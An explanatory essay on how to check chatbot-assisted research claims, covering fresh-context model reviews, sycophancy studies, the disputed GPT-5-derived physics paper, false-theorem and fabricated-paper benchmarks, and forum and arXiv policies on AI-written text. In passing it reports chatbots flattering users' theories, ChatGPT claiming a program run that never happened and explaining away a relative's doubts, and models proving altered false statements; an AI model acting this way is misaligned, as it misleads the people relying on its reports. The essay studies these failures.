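A second language model can do a quick and useful first check, as long as it hasn't seen the conversation that produced the claim. It can often find earlier work or a mistake in the algebra. Its overall verdict is much weaker evidence, because the verdict depends heavily on which model is used and how the question is worded.

In a *fresh-context check*, the user gives the claim to a model that has no memory of the earlier conversation, without saying whose work it is. Brooks did something close to this when he described his theory to Gemini as a hypothetical.

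### eggsyntax's procedure

In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, eggsyntax puts this check first and asks readers to do it even if they do nothing else. The check takes a few minutes and includes several precautions.

| Precaution | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Use a leading model that has never discussed the idea, ideally through a new account, or at least with memory and personalisation off | Saved notes can carry the first chatbot's enthusiasm into the new chat |
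| Decide how much the answer will count before reading it | People easily find reasons to dismiss an unwelcome verdict |
| Attach one document with the main claims and the evidence | A conversation gives the model hints about the answer the user hopes for |
| Call the work "the attached project", not "my theory" | Models tend to validate work that users present as their own |
| Use a fixed set of questions | Improvised questions can be leading |
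| Don't show the criticism to the original chatbot | It may explain the criticism away |

Under the prompt, the model must write a 200-word summary and then answer five questions: how scientifically valid the project is; how novel it is; whether it is science, art or something else; whether all the mathematics is correct; and whether the author is doing interesting research with a language model or only believes so. The model must also consider several hypotheses, giving each a probability as it goes along, and finish with an email to the author. The email helps maintain the impression that the author is someone other than the user.

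Authors can ask the new model how to fix the problems it found. But eggsyntax warns that in a long discussion its answers may start to mislead them too, once their messages reveal what they want.

One commenter objected to deciding beforehand how much weight to give the model's answer. The commenter thought authors should engage with the model's arguments, because it may misunderstand complex work. eggsyntax replied that people who have been fooled already have plenty of feedback on details but lack a judgement of the whole, and that they will dismiss that judgement unless they have committed in advance to giving it weight. An author can do both by first deciding how much the verdict will count and then examining each objection on its merits.

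Readers tried the prompt in 2025, with mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was full of praise for the imitation crank essay about ageing extending lifespan. GPT-5 searched the web several times and was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the essayist's own opinion. eggsyntax had also found Gemini too flattering and planned to stop recommending it. Another reader asked GPT-5 Pro to compare a very long chatbot-written text with several well-known essays, and it ranked the chatbot's text first. A different prompt got the same text classified as the work of a crank.

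### Do the precautions help?

Experiments support some of the precautions, though the effects are not always large. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had a model look for them. The F1 score combines the share of errors that the model found with the share of its complaints that were right. A review in a new session scored 28.6 percent and one in the session that had produced the document scored 27.1 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. But a second review in the original session scored 21.7 percent, significantly worse than the review in a new session.

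Asking again can therefore do harm. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes another of Song's experiments, in which a second round of review raised the number of false complaints by 62 percent. Neither experiment involved weeks of mutual praise between a user and a chatbot, so both may understate how much a fresh start matters for a breakthrough claim.

The advice not to say "my theory" also has some support. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's opinion made models more likely to agree, while the user's stated expertise had little effect. It also compared first-person opinions with the same opinions attributed to a third person. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that first-person phrasing brings out sycophancy.

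But describing a document in the third person isn't always neutral. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that models deferred much more to an opinion when the prompt attributed it to a suitable authority, such as a board-certified physician on a medical question. So an author should say that a stranger wrote the document, without giving the stranger any credentials.

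### The physics paper whose main idea came from GPT-5

The published physics paper that OpenAI's president promoted shows what such checks can miss. Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, announced in late 2025 that GPT-5 had supplied the paper's main idea.

In standard quantum mechanics, the rule for how a system changes doesn't depend on the system's current state. Physicists call this linearity. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, asked whether a nonlinear version could be compatible with relativity. Relativity allows physicists to slice spacetime into successive moments in many different ways, and their predictions shouldn't depend on the choice. GPT-5 proposed using this requirement as a test. Take two points *x* and *y* so far apart that no light signal can connect them, and push the slice forward a little at each. The order of the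 two pushes must make no difference:

[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0

Here |Ψ⟩ is the state, δ/δσ(x) is the effect of a small push at *x*, and the brackets stand for the difference between the two orders. Hsu concluded that nonlinear theories generally fail the test.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, disagreed. In *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he first called the paper correct but unnecessary, because Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had answered the question 35 years earlier. When he looked more closely, he found a worse problem, which he details in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The test detects whether a theory is *local*, meaning what happens at a point depends only on conditions at that point.

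| | Local theory | Nonlocal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Passes | Fails |
| Nonlinear | Passes | Fails |

The test gives the same result whether or not a theory is linear. It even passes the local nonlinear theory that Gisin and Polchinski had ruled out because it would allow faster-than-light signals. Their argument depends on entanglement, a link between distant particles that the test does not take into account.

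Hsu acknowledges that the local nonlinear theory passes if operations at distant points don't affect each other, but argues that this assumption breaks down over time. Diósi (2026) rejects that argument in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* and calls the paper's central claim incorrect. Kajuri is kinder in *AI's First Physics Paper*, and would have been impressed if a graduate student had come up with the idea, but points out that GPT-5 missed a 1994 result that undermines the whole approach.

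Oppenheim also gave the paper to several models. Gemini 3.0 called it a breakthrough but changed its verdict as soon as he mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 identified without help that the paper contributed nothing new. But GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed the deeper error, that the test measures the wrong property, until he pointed them towards it.

A model's agreement with a criticism is weak evidence too. Oppenheim describes how a model praised a paper in *Nature*, couldn't find the mistakes when he said there were at least two, and called the paper fatally flawed after reading his critique. To test whether such a reversal is meaningful, a user could also present a false objection in a separate chat and see whether the model accepts it.

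According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, Hsu had one model generate ideas and another check them, using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, with DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the last rounds. So five models, an experienced physicist and the journal all missed the error, as did Oppenheim on his first reading.

In a comment under Oppenheim's post, Hsu replied that researchers still propose nonlinear theories and that the question deserves a closer look with the methods of quantum field theory. Kaplan and Rajendran proposed one such theory, which fails the new test although they believe it escapes the old objection. Hsu suggested that the test might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. Oppenheim answers in the manuscript that the theory fails because it is nonlocal, and that the old objection applies to it anyway. Hsu replied to Kajuri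 that the 1994 result concerns evolution over large distances in spacetime and is logically separate from the small pushes in his test. Hsu had warned that non-experts who use AI in frontier research would probably produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output".

### False theorems and invented results

The BrokenArXiv benchmark measures how often models go along with a false claim. Each model is asked to prove results from recent mathematics papers that have been altered to make them false, and it succeeds if it objects or admits that it can't. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores of 72 percent for GPT-5.5, 38 percent for GPT-5.4, 16 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and under 5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 also scored 95 percent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, so lack of ability doesn't explain its low score on BrokenArXiv. Companies have since released stronger models,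 but in these results the gap between solving problems and questioning them was very wide.

The wording of the request explains part of the gap. On the 56 problems from March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided giving a false proof only 14 percent of the time when asked for a proof. When asked whether the statement was true or false, it correctly rejected 61 percent of the false versions. Asking a model to "help me prove this" is therefore a much weaker check than asking whether the statement is true. Having the model criticise and revise its proof up to twice raised the 14 percent to 35 percent. Models often tried to repair the proof when they should have rejected the statement.

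Invented experiments are harder to catch than false theorems, because the text may contain no contradiction. *BadScientist* (2025) had an AI agent write unsound papers with fabricated results and submitted them to model reviewers, including o3 and GPT-4.1. The reviewers accepted many of the papers, often after raising concerns about integrity. Attempts to detect the fabrications did barely better than guessing, and adding integrity checks sometimes raised the acceptance rate. Those models are now old, but even a perfect reader can't tell from a well-written report whether somebody ran the experiment.

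### Do models agree with expert reviewers?

Models agree fairly well with reviewers on real conference papers. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) tested an AI review product, AIPR, on 300 submissions to the ICLR conference, half of which had been rejected. The hypotheses were public before any comparison with the conference's decisions, which were made after the model's training data ended.

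Georgantas also had GPT-5.4 score 100 of the papers using a single paragraph of instructions. It scored a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 80 percent of the time. The full product did so 87 percent of the time, but the difference may be due to chance. When a smaller model was used to score all 300 papers, the conference had rejected 90 percent of the lowest-scoring fifth and 18 percent of the highest-scoring fifth. The product's scores correlated with the reviewers' ratings at 0.52 to 0.60.

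Georgantas recommends the scores only for flagging weak papers. Even the rejected submissions mostly came from people who know how to write a research paper, so the result may not carry over to a theory from a chatbot conversation. Part of the agreement between the scores and the reviewers may also be between one model and another, because *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that an AI-text detector classified 21 percent of that year's ICLR reviews as entirely AI-generated.

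### What if a harsh model rejects everything?

If a model told to be harsh attacks every document, its rejection of any one document isn't evidence against it. This is a serious objection to the fresh-context check, and eggsyntax's experience only partly answers it. eggsyntax found that models given the suggested prompt still tend to give projects the benefit of the doubt. A commenter suspected that they do this mainly for ideas that sound clever, and wouldn't do it for a correct idea that sounds stupid.

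Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, measured the problem in a small model they had trained to be sceptical of mathematical statements. After the training, it rejected 79 percent of false statements, but also 51.5 percent of true ones, up from 38.5 percent before. On a test of only false statements, its score rose from 40 to 87 percent. The team points out that a model that always answers "false" would score 100 percent on such a test, but 50 percent on one with equal numbers of true and false statements.

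A model that checks its own work can also be too harsh. In an experiment in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model rejected 35 percent of its own correct answers, and its reviews did not significantly improve accuracy. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from a different model family. This is a reason to use another company's model for the check.

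An author can find out how informative a particular reviewer is by giving it documents of known quality along with the claim:

1. Collect 20 sound documents and 20 unsound ones from the same field, too recent for the model to have seen in training.
2. Make them similar in length and style, and remove names and journals.
3. Submit each one in a new chat with the same prompt and with web search off, and ask for a verdict of "sound" or "unsound".
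4. Count how many sound documents the model approves (the *hit rate*) and how many unsound ones (the *false-alarm rate*).

An approval multiplies the odds that a claim is sound by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. A rejection multiplies them by (1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate). The first three rows of this table use invented rates, and the last two use the measured rates for mathematical statements.

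| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Approval multiplies odds by | Rejection multiplies odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging prompt | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| Harsh prompt | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Neutral prompt | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 39% | 2.1 | 0.31 |
| Euston | 48.5% | 21% | 2.3 | 0.65 |

The harsh reviewer in the table is useless, as the objection predicts. But if it approved five of the sound documents and still only one of the unsound ones, each of its rare approvals would make the odds that a document is sound five times higher. An encouraging reviewer's rare rejections are worth taking seriously, although its praise is almost no evidence that a document is sound.

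An author who is 90 percent sure of a discovery should be only about 69 percent sure after a rejection from the neutral reviewer. An approval should do little to convince anyone else, since it raises the chance that the discovery is real from 1 in 2,000, the base rate assumed earlier, to about 1 in 500. These estimates are rough because they rely on only 40 documents. Four false alarms in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 8 to 42 percent.

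The choice of documents matters more than their number. If the unsound ones are rejected forum posts about resonance and the sound ones are journal articles, the model can sort them by vocabulary alone. Pairs of similar documents, one sound and one unsound, make a better test. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collects mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error, so the original and corrected versions could form such a pair. For an AI design, a knowledgeable friend could change one step in a sound description so that the design no longer works.

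### Which jobs to give a model

Searching for earlier work is one of the best uses of a model. Oppenheim considers models great at it, especially for people who don't know which words to search for. But the user has to ask for the search, since GPT-5 didn't connect the 1994 result with Hsu's question unprompted. A model with web access can also look up every reference, which people often neglect to do. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 contained invented citations that the reviewers missed.

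Models are good but not perfect at checking algebra and written proofs. In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether a proof was right 88 percent of the time on olympiad problems and 87 percent on university ones. It was less accurate at finding the first wrong step, at 72 and 75 percent. Adding formal checks of individual steps raised the accuracy of the overall verdict to about 93 percent. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) found that GPT models did substantially better on research problems in computer science when one model wrote the proof and another criticised it.

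Formal proof checking is the most reliable option because a program such as Lean decides whether the proof is valid. Models can now do much of the proof writing. In *OEIS Open* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30 percent of 492 open conjectures about number sequences, at an average cost of $10 per success. The user still has to make sure that the model hasn't changed the question. MathArena restores the original statement before checking, rejects proofs that add new axioms, and looks for altered definitions.

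A model can also write and run code, and the output of a real run doesn't depend on the model's assessment of the theory. The author should look at the program and its output, or run it again, because a chatbot can report a run that never happened, as ChatGPT did with Brooks.

Models are much less reliable at judging whether a result is important, whether the experiments behind it happened, and whether a test measures what its author thinks it does. Narrower questions can help with the last of these. When Oppenheim asked models to review Hsu's paper, none of them noticed that the criterion tests the wrong property. A question such as "What does the criterion give for a theory that is linear but nonlocal?" calls for a calculation, and the answer shows that the criterion doesn't detect nonlinearity. But somebody has to think of the question, and in this case it took a specialist.

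## What do forums do with these submissions, and does it work?

Forums mostly sort these submissions by how the author produced the text before considering what it says. This kind of rule, called a *provenance filter*, saves moderators a great deal of time, but nobody seems to have measured how many good ideas it rejects.

### LessWrong's rules

In 2023 a member of the LessWrong team read every new user's first post or comment before it appeared. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains why the team then began publishing what it rejected. When moderators let weak posts through, many readers waste time on them and the author collects downvotes, but when moderators reject posts privately, nobody else can catch the moderators' mistakes. With a public log, anyone can look for good posts among the rejected ones. An author who disagrees with a rejection can write to the team or raise it in an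 open discussion thread.

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* added rules about language models in March 2025. Established users may use a model to help them write if they spend at least one minute per 50 words on the result. They must vouch for everything in it, leave out whatever they can't verify or don't understand, and avoid the typical style of a chatbot. They may also put unedited AI text in a labelled, collapsible section. First-time writers may not use any AI text. As an exception, an AI agent may post without a human partner if it has little-known information that would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

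In March 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* said that the ban on chatbot style had in practice been a ban on AI writing. Moderators had enforced it mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else. The new policy defines "LLM output" as text that a model wrote, even if a person later edited it, and text that a person wrote but a model substantially revised. It must go in a block labeled with the model's name. Text that a model only lightly edited doesn't count, and neither do ideas or facts that an author found with a model's help and put into their own words.

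The site enforces the rule with an AI-text detector, automatically rejecting any post whose text outside the blocks scores above a threshold. This now applies to established users too, and the team has lowered the threshold. New users may use the blocks, but a first post that consists mostly of them is unlikely to be accepted.

### The Effective Altruism Forum and the archives

The Effective Altruism Forum decided against a ban. It first asked authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post, but people who had used a model only for research, or not at all, added needless disclosures, and some low-effort AI posts opened with a claim that the author had substantially edited the text. Since 3 July 2026, the forum has instead used a commercial detector called Pangram to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Other posts get no label. Authors can preview the label by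 saving a draft, and can dispute it with the moderators. The preview is fair to honest authors, but it also lets others reword a text until the label disappears.

arXiv permits AI help if authors disclose it and take responsibility for the result. Its newer restrictions mostly limit what people may submit and how often. According to *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer science section accepts review articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review elsewhere. In January 2026 arXiv stopped treating an academic email address as a sufficient qualification for new authors, who now need an endorsement. Since October, as Gault reports, nobody may submit more than two papers a month or have more than three under consideration at once.

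arXiv also suspends authors for a year if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* gives Thomas Dietterich's examples, such as invented references or a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the suspension, authors may have to get papers through peer review before arXiv will take them. Steinn Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that three such papers usually end the restriction. This rule is easier to defend than a ban on AI writing, because a reference to a paper that doesn't exist shows carelessness whoever wrote the sentence.

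SocArXiv, an archive for the social sciences, took the strictest measure. For about three months from November 2025, it turned away most papers about AI, including any that proposed AI models. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to relieve the moderators, give the archive time to write a policy and encourage authors to find other outlets.

| Site | AI-written text | Enforcement | Consequence |
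|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Only in labelled blocks | Detector, then moderators | Automatic rejection |
| Effective Altruism Forum | Permitted | Detector | A label, and sometimes a place off the front page |
| arXiv | Permitted if authors disclose and check it | Detection tool, moderators and readers' complaints | Rejection, or a one-year suspension for unchecked output |

### Does it matter who wrote the words?

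LessWrong's current policy draws on an essay by the user TsviBT, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. TsviBT argues that readers want access to the thinking behind a text as well as the text itself. People who assert something imply that they know what their terms mean, that they believe the claim for good reasons and that they will answer questions about it. Readers remember who turned out to be right, and trust people accordingly. If a chatbot wrote the claim, the person who posted it may discover when questioned that they don't believe it.

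The essay also argues that if a chatbot's text contains something surprising, would-be posters don't know that it is true unless they have investigated it, and if they have, they could write something better themselves. If the text contains nothing surprising, the essay sees little reason to post it.

This fits many breakthrough claims well. If a reader asks what "drift" measures, someone who invented the term for a purpose can explain it, but someone who got it from a chatbot has to go back and ask the chatbot.

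But the argument fits Liam Price's solution to Erdős Problem 1196 poorly, because Price could not have defended the proof under questioning. Mathematicians didn't need to trust him because they could check each step themselves. An author's testimony matters most when readers can't verify a claim, such as whether an experiment took place, and least when the text comes with a proof they can check or a program they can run.

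Other critics reply that people are unreliable witnesses too, or that most serious use of a model is a collaboration that fits neither category. TsviBT partly accepts the second point, saying the objection gets weaker the more a person changes the text.

### Effort as a price of entry

Before LessWrong had a policy, the writer Gwern proposed one in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*. Gwern thought that a comment should never take its author much less effort than it takes its readers, but did not object to AI as such. A chatbot can write a 1,500-word post in a minute. Reading it takes six minutes at 250 words a minute, so a hundred readers spend ten hours on it. The half hour that LessWrong asked for in 2025 would match the reading time of only five people, but it would at least deter people from posting text they hadn't read.

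Effort also used to be a signal, because few people would write thousands of words about an idea they didn't take seriously. One critic of the 2026 policy suggested restoring that signal by recording how long authors spend editing a draft. That would catch people who paste in a text and leave, but it would do little about people who sincerely believe their mistaken theories, because they often work very hard on them. Allan Brooks, for example, spent about 300 hours on his theory.

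### Should moderators judge only the content?

Critics of provenance filters want moderators to judge ideas regardless of where they came from. One LessWrong user pointed out that somebody who guides an AI agent to a good piece of alignment research must now also persuade people to read it despite the AI label. The user suggested a credit that trusted members could spend on AI-written posts and would lose by posting rubbish.

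A moderator answered by asking the user to look through the rejected posts and say whether the site would be better with them. The moderator also thought that a human expert who had verified a result could write it up or back it with their reputation. That works for an established researcher, but not for an unknown author, who has no such reputation.

One member of the Effective Altruism Forum, who works more than 60 hours a week and writes slowly, often has to choose between developing a post with a chatbot and not writing it. The growing hostility to AI text has made this member feel alienated from a community they have belonged to for about six years. Another member wants AI-written posts deleted. This member wants to read newcomers' posts but can't find the real ones among the generated ones.

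People who write in a second language have the strongest complaint about fairness. Since February 2026 arXiv has required every paper to be in English or include a full English translation, and the deciding factor was the availability of free translation software, according to Physics Today (2026). The announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments, a record for the server. But if an author uses a chatbot to translate a first post for LessWrong, the detector may reject it.

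LessWrong's defenders can answer that light grammar corrections are fine. They can also say that TsviBT prefers a person's clumsy sentence to a model's smooth one because a reader can often work out what the person meant. But readers don't always make that effort for a stranger. An author could post the original text under the translation to show a moderator who wrote it.

Judging a submission by its wording also misses mistakes in its ideas. In the discussion of the 2026 policy, commenters brought up a post about solar storms, researched with a language model, that the site had selected for special attention. An expert who later saw it reportedly found most of its plasma physics wrong. A moderator who had defended the selection conceded that the post had more errors than they would have wanted, but tentatively thought its main point still held. LessWrong's rule wouldn't have stopped such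 a post if its author had written every word, and it wouldn't stop a breakthrough claim that somebody had carefully rewritten in their own words.

### Where the moderators disagree

Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, worries more than his colleagues about what AI text does to the site's culture. He thinks more than three quarters of users make a mistake when they give a model a significant part in their writing. His main concern is that people who post a text vouch for each statement in it as interesting and worth adding to the discussion, whoever's opinion it is. He would make blocks of AI text look like quotations so that readers who skim couldn't mistake them for the author's words.

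Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, designed the blocks to be unobtrusive. He wants authors to feel free to include AI text, and expects that a glaring label would discourage them from labelling it honestly. Several readers said they hadn't noticed where the block in the announcement began or ended, since little changes except the typeface. Another uses a feed reader, which drops the marking.

The line between light and heavy editing also proved hard to draw. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, dictates a rough draft, has Gemini turn it into prose in his style, and then edits that. Taken literally, the new rule would have put several of his popular posts inside AI blocks. Moderators told him that the posts were fine, and Raemon noted that all of them scored 0.0 on the detector. Habryka suggested that authors like him could ask for permission before publishing. But he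 wouldn't rely on their assurance that they stand behind a text, because even respected users often misjudge this.

This is a sensible result for Nanda, but newcomers can't tell how to apply the rule just by reading it. In practice, the outcome depends on the detector's score and the moderators' impression.

### How accurate are the detectors?

Companies that sell AI detectors often advertise that their products wrongly flag fewer than 1 percent of human-written texts. Critics cite much worse figures. A 2025 study found that one detector, GPTZero, gave human-written essays of 350 to 800 words an average 14.75 percent probability of being AI-written.

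The false-positive rate can't be calculated from that average alone. If every essay had scored 14.75 percent, a forum that rejects posts scoring above 90 percent would have rejected none of them. If some had scored just above 90 and the rest zero, it would have rejected up to about 16 percent (14.75 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.16). The threshold therefore matters as much as the detector. One newcomer to LessWrong complained that detectors had given scores of 55, 60 and 70 percent to three papers written without AI. A 90 percent threshold would have let all three through.

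The Effective Altruism Forum's moderators have used Pangram behind the scenes to check authors' disclosures, and they describe it as remarkably accurate. But they had no independent record of whether a person or an AI had written each post, so they may have missed cases where Pangram and their own impression were both wrong. LessWrong hasn't published an error rate for its system either. Its moderators also refer to Pangram scores, so an author whose natural style triggers the detector on one forum will probably trigger it on the other.

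Any measurement also goes out of date. In the discussion of the 2025 policy, one commenter warned that people and software had learned to recognise the chatbot prose of mid-2024, and that companies were improving their models' style. A moderator agreed that detection had become much harder within a month or two, and expected it to fail before long. That forecast was at least premature, because a year later the site was relying on detection more than before. Sigurðsson says that arXiv has plenty of possible tools, but that testing and installing them takes a lot of work when they soon stop being useful.

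### What reviewing and rejecting cost

In mid-2025, LessWrong received about ten chatbot-dependent texts a day, in a queue of about 30 new users. The table shows how many hours reviewers would need in a 30-day month.

| Time per submission | 10 a day | 30 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute, to skim it and pick a standard message | 5 hours | 15 hours |
| 10 minutes, to read it, find a fault and explain it | 50 hours | 150 hours |
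| 2 hours, to check a claimed experiment | 600 hours | 1,800 hours |

Spending ten minutes on everyone in the queue would be close to a full-time job. At arXiv, which depends on volunteers, ten minutes for each of the 40,363 submissions in September 2026 would take about 6,700 hours, or 42 people working full-time. Boboris reports that those submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. Dietterich told Gault that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result, so reviewing weak papers carefully can also delay other authors' work.

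The number of human-written posts a forum wrongly rejects depends on its detector's false-positive rate. If a forum receives 500 human-written posts a month, about as many as LessWrong accepted in February 2026, a rate of 0.1 percent means it wrongly rejects one every two months. At 1 percent it wrongly rejects five a month, and at 10 percent it rejects fifty.

A larger share of the same detector's rejections are also wrong among established users than among newcomers. Suppose it catches 95 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text. If 600 of 900 new users in a month submit AI text, the detector correctly rejects 570 of them and wrongly rejects 3 of the others, so about 1 rejection in 200 is wrong. If only 10 of 500 posts by established users are AI-written, it catches 9 or 10 of them and wrongly rejects about 5 others, so about a third of its rejections are wrong, though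 these users at least know how to contact a moderator about a mistake.

A provenance filter also turns away real results that a chatbot did write up. If 1 breakthrough claim in 2,000 is real, as assumed earlier, spending ten minutes on each claim means about 333 hours of reading for every real one, and ten minutes might not be enough to recognise it. An organisation that urgently wants new ideas about AI safety might think the reading worthwhile, but a forum with a few moderators doesn't have the time. Rejecting a real result does less harm if the author takes it somewhere else, as someone with a proof can, and more if the rejection makes them give up.

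### What is known about the effects

The Effective Altruism Forum's experience is fairly good evidence that self-reporting doesn't work, since moderators saw careful authors disclose too much and careless ones too little. The effect of labels on readers is less clear. Some LessWrong users say they skip the AI blocks, which saves them time but gives authors a reason not to use the blocks.

arXiv's limit on submissions hasn't yet reduced the total. Growth may have slowed in October, since the previous year's pace works out at about 3.7 percent a month and the daily average rose by only about 1 percent, but one month is too short to tell. It is also unclear how much LessWrong's filters contributed to the drop in posts about awakened chatbots.

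Nobody appears to have counted the real contributions that these rules turn away. This could be done for LessWrong, because its rejected posts are public. Experts could read a random sample of them, mixed with accepted posts on similar subjects, without seeing the moderators' verdicts. If they found nothing valuable in 300 rejected posts, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 percent (by the rule of thumb 3 ÷ 300). To rule out a rate of 1 in 2,000, they would have to read about 6,000 rejected posts, which would take 1,000 hours at ten minutes each. A small study could therefore show whether the filter often rejects ordinary good posts, but it would provide little evidence about rare breakthroughs.

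What rejected authors do next is also unknown. Some may drop the idea or write a better post, and others may resubmit after asking a chatbot to make the text sound more human.

### How should a moderator answer?

LessWrong attached three standard messages to a post by Deckard (2025), *Why Scaling Creates “Out-of-Nowhere” Jumps*. The first says the site doesn't accept work that relies on a language model, and that new concepts about recursion or emergence are generally less novel than they seem. The last says the site holds posts on AI to a high standard, and recommends a short text focused on the author's strongest argument instead of a comprehensive essay.

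The message between them says that the writing seems likely to come from an "LLM sycophancy trap". It explains that a model responds with endless patience and enthusiasm to whatever interests the user, so people come to think their work is more useful than it is. It advises them to talk to language models less, discuss their ideas with people they know, and start again with smaller, more specific questions. The moderators acknowledge that this is a little rude and sad, but say they get too many such posts to answer each one.

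Some of this advice is good, because a small, specific question is easier to check and a friend hasn't spent weeks agreeing with the chatbot. But friends may not know the subject, and when Brooks's brother expressed doubts, ChatGPT explained them away. The message also relies on a guess about how the author came to believe the idea. If the guess is wrong, the author has a reason to ignore the rest, and even if it is right, the message doesn't identify a mistake in the idea.

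No study seems to compare ways of answering such authors, but several people in the cases described earlier changed their minds. Brooks asked a different chatbot, a member of his support group hired programmers, and Kevin Barreto heard from another user about an earlier paper. Each received information about their specific claim from outside the conversation that had produced it. By contrast, one person who read eggsyntax's general list of warning signs carried on with the project. These are only a few cases, and people who never changed their minds are less likely to have told anyone about it.

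They suggest that pointing out one specific fault is more useful than a page of general advice. A reply to *The Black Paper*, for example, could say that a reader can't recover "dead-end occupations" from its supposedly lossless symbol, and ask the author to show the symbol to ten people and count how many of the seventeen kinds of stagnation they can name. Such a reply takes a few minutes to write, makes no guess about the author, and gives them a test they can run without a chatbot.

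The moderator can add that they will reply again only once there is a result. Otherwise the author may send back a long rebuttal from the chatbot, and the moderator would be arguing with a program that can keep generating replies indefinitely. If an author writes that they have stopped sleeping or think that somebody is watching them, correcting the theory isn't enough, and the moderator should encourage them to talk to someone close to them or to a doctor.

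### A submission that a stranger can check in ten minutes

Forums could make specific replies easier to write by asking unknown authors to submit a short form before a full post. A 300-word limit would leave enough room for the following parts.

| What the author provides | What the reviewer does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The claim in one sentence, without new terms | Restates it in other words | 1 |
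| The closest earlier work, and what is different | Looks it up | 3 |
| A result that would show the claim to be wrong | Considers whether it could happen | 1 |
| The main result, with the baseline and the number of runs | Compares the figures | 2 |
| A link to a short program or a machine-checked proof | Runs it | 2 |
| What a chatbot did, and what the author checked personally | Picks one point to ask about | 1 |

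bloc97's Reddit post about longer context windows would have fitted easily, because it already contained nearly everything in the table. A reviewer would still need a small example prepared in advance to run the code in two minutes.

An AI safety proposal often has no program to run. Its author could instead describe the failure it should prevent, the causal path, and the most likely way around the proposal.

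The form would help people who write in a second language, since 300 plain words are easier to write than a long essay, and mistakes in them are easier to forgive. Software could return incomplete forms with a note about what's missing, so moderators would spend their ten minutes only on complete ones. An author who can't name a result that would prove the claim wrong might also learn something from trying.

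A chatbot can fill in the form too, and will do it well, so the reviewer should give the most weight to the program or proof and the least to the wording, and should ask the author one question about something they say they checked. A submission that passes these checks has had only ten minutes of attention, which is enough to decide whether an expert should spend an hour on it.
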